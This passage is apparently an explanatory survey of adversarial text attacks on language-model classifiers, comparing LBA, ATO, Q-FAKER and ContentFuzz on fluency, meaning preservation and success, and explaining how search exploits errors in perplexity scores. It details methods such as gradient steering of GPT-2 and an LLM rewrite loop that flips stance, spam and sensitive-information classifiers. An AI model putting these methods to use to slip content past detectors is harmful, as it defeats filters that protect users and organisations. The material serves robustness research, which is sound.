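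Long texts also kept their original labels more often. In a test with a somewhat larger query budget, ten volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of LBA's IMDB reviews and 70.4% of its MR sentences. TextHoaxer's figures were 88.6% and 66.0%. The volunteers weren't asked about fluency.

Using both parts of the score, Q and A, gave an average perplexity of 209.3 on MR, compared with 236.8 for Q alone and 263.4 for A alone. Including a measure of attack strength improves fluency because a search that finds more misleading texts has more of them to choose from.

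A stronger victim model made fluent attacks harder. LBA succeeded on 71.7% of MR sentences against GPT-4o, compared with 90.7% against BERT. It also changed 19.8% of the words, compared with 14.0%, and average perplexity rose to 308.

LBA can only choose among the synonyms on its lists. In a restaurant review that praised the service as "top notch", it replaced "notch" with "buttocks", even though its search used a grammar check, a perplexity score and a similarity score.

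### Fluency by one score and not by another

The clearest case of a misleading fluency score comes from machine translation. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) tried to create harder test sentences for translation systems by replacing tokens in ordinary English texts to lower a score that predicts translation quality. Optimizing that score alone produced nonsense, so they added fluency to the search in two ways.

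ATO-Direct allows only about 10,000 whole words as replacements. Its objective adds the loss of an acceptability classifier to the difficulty score. The method then picks the text with the lowest perplexity from all those it has tried. The first phase of ATO-TwoPhase uses the same objective but may insert pieces of words. The second phase no longer optimizes for difficulty and runs 40 steps to lower perplexity under Qwen 2.5-72B, a large open language model.

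One trace started with "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." The first phase turned this into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today." The second phase ended with "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." This is good English, but its meaning is unrelated to the original. That doesn't matter for a translation test, but an attacker who has to keep the meaning couldn't use it.

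Most results were less readable than this one. Thirteen annotators rated versions of 25 texts for grammar and for how likely each version was to appear online. The perplexity figures come from a set of 200 texts.

| Version | Perplexity | Grammar, out of 5 | Plausibility, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Two words replaced by a prompted language model | 119.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
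| ATO-Direct | 224.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 68.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

ATO-TwoPhase's texts match the originals in perplexity, but people rated their grammar the worst of the four. The prompted model's texts have a much higher perplexity, yet people rated their grammar 1.4 points higher. The difference between the two ATO methods is less certain because their margins of error overlap slightly. ATO-TwoPhase's sentences include one about methods that "will not mince to people" with diabetes and one about a pump with "a lifetime manufacturer joist".

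The second phase also needs a lot of computing time. Processing 350 texts took about 191 hours on high-end graphics processors, or roughly half an hour per text.

### Why a search finds the errors in a score

Perplexity is a reasonable, if noisy, guide to ordinary texts. It becomes less reliable once a search selects texts because their perplexity is low. Suppose that a fluency score s is the true fluency q plus an error u:

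s = q + u

For a text picked at random, the error is as likely to be positive as negative, but the text with the best score out of many probably has both good fluency and an error in its favour. If fluency q and error u are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical text comes from the error. The winner's error averages about 1.8 standard deviations in its favour with 100 texts to choose from, and about 2.7 with 10,000. The score therefore overstates the winner's fluency by more when the search is more thorough.

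In this simple case true fluency still improves, though by less than the score suggests. But an adversarial search may have few fluent texts to choose from, because it is limited to texts that mislead the victim model or because it starts from a text that an earlier phase has already ruined. In that case, the best scores will depend more on scoring errors. The second phase of ATO-TwoPhase scored about 3,200 candidates at each of its 40 steps and kept the text with the lowest perplexity overall, so it had roughly 128,000 chances to find a text that Qwen scores as more fluent than it is.

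A gradient makes this more direct because it shows which change would improve the score most, whether that change helps a reader or exploits a quirk of the scoring model. Following the gradient can therefore exploit any of the known faults of perplexity, such as its tendency to score familiar phrases well whether or not they make sense together.

Combining several scores helps if their errors differ, because a faulty text then passes only if every score misses the fault. LBA combines scores, and ATO-Direct pairs an acceptability classifier with a separate perplexity model. Several scores can still miss the same fault, as with "top buttocks".

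### Rewriting whole sentences

If single replacements keep clashing with the words around them, a language model can write the surrounding words as well. The Q-FAKER attack by Na and colleagues keeps the first half of a text and has GPT-2 write a new second half. The attack never queries the victim model. Instead, the attacker adds a small classifier to GPT-2 and trains that classifier for the victim's task on different data.

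GPT-2 writes one token at a time. Before each token, the attack calculates how GPT-2's internal state h would have to change to raise the small classifier's loss, and moves it in that direction:

h̃ = h + α ∇L / ‖∇L‖

It repeats this ten times with α = 0.06. The altered state gives new probabilities p̃ for the next token, which the attack combines with GPT-2's normal probabilities p:

p(next token) ∝ p^0.03 · p̃^0.97

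The normal probabilities are meant to protect fluency, but an exponent of 0.03 gives them hardly any influence. If GPT-2 normally assigns one word a probability 1,000 times lower than another's, this term reduces the word's relative chance by only about a fifth. The text is fluent mainly because small changes to the state preserve most of what GPT-2 learned about English.

On Amazon reviews, Q-FAKER's texts had an average perplexity of 25.95, compared with 1,280.94 for BERT-ATTACK. They also had slightly fewer grammar errors than the original reviews. Four people rated altered texts from two other datasets as more natural than the originals, at 4.11 against 3.93 out of 5 for one dataset and 3.87 against 3.64 for the other. Na and colleagues point out that the originals were mostly informal and ungrammatical, which gave GPT-2 an advantage.

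Q-FAKER is less reliable at preserving meaning. Its similarity to the original text was 0.75 on the Amazon reviews but only 0.53 to 0.57 on three other datasets, where BERT-ATTACK scored 0.76 to 0.83. GPT-4o-mini compared 166 pairs of texts from the two attacks and chose Q-FAKER's as more natural in 102, but as better at preserving meaning in only 84. Keeping less than half of the original text raised the success rate but sharply lowered similarity.

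An average similarity score doesn't show which part of the message is missing. In a test on detecting sensitive company information, the original sentence placed two people in "enrons office of the chairman". Q-FAKER's version places them in "the same enrons group", which reads well but loses the most specific fact in the sentence. If that fact made the text sensitive, the classifier's new answer would be correct. A spammer would have a similar problem if the rewrite lost the link or the offer. Human labels give some reassurance, since people labelled 82% of the altered texts correctly on one such dataset, against 84% of the originals.

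Q-FAKER's success varied greatly between tasks. With one attempt per text, it misled the classifiers on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in two collections of sensitive information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% of texts in two spam collections.

A newer model can rewrite the whole text on instruction. He, Tang and Chen (2026), in *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media*, built ContentFuzz for people whose posts reach only readers who already agree with them. It rewrites a post so that a stance classifier, which labels posts as for, against or neutral on a topic, gives a different answer. The procedure is a simple loop:

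1. From the versions it has so far, ContentFuzz takes the one for which the classifier is least confident in the original label.
2. It prompts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, to write five new versions with minimal edits and the same meaning.
3. It runs the classifier on each. If a label changes, it stops.
4. Otherwise it keeps every version that lowered the classifier's confidence and starts again.

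In one test on tweets, the attack took at most two rounds on half of the posts where it succeeded, but a few difficult posts raised the average to 15. The attack needs the classifier's confidence as well as its label.

He and colleagues compared two attacks on a BERT classifier, ContentFuzz and BERT-ATTACK. The perplexity ratio is the altered text's perplexity divided by the original's. BERTScore measures the similarity of the two texts by comparing them token by token, using vectors that reflect each token's context.

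| Texts | Attack | Success | BERTScore | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | BERT-ATTACK | 37.1% | 0.934 | 4.12 |
| Tweets | ContentFuzz | 56.3% | 0.889 | 0.42 |
| Online debates | BERT-ATTACK | 67.9% | 0.959 | 2.38 |
| Online debates | ContentFuzz | 88.3% | 0.878 | 0.32 |

ContentFuzz succeeds more often, and its text is more predictable than the original human writing. But the ratio of 0.42 also suggests that the model has replaced personal style with a more standard one, despite a prompt to keep the author's voice.

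BERTScore gives higher scores to attacks that leave most words in place, so He and colleagues also used a model that predicts whether one text follows from another. For tweets, the rewrite followed from the original in 80.6% of cases, but the original followed from the rewrite in only 66.7%, so about a third of the rewrites no longer supported everything in the original. Contradictions were rare, at 1.9% and 4.3% in the two directions. For longer posts, one text followed from the other in at least 92% of cases in both directions.

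Rewriting also gives up the control that word-level attacks have over which words change. An attack that swaps words can lock a name, a price or the word "not", and it leaves the words it doesn't replace unchanged. A prompt can include the same restriction, but someone has to check whether the model followed it. He and colleagues had people check only the examples printed in their paper. They and two outside researchers agreed that every one of those rewrites kept the core meaning. In one example, the rewrite of a tweet against legal abortion refers to "a disturbing increase in the loss of young lives" and doesn't mention abortion. The classifier changed its label from "against" to "neutral", and a reader who hadn't seen the original might well agree.
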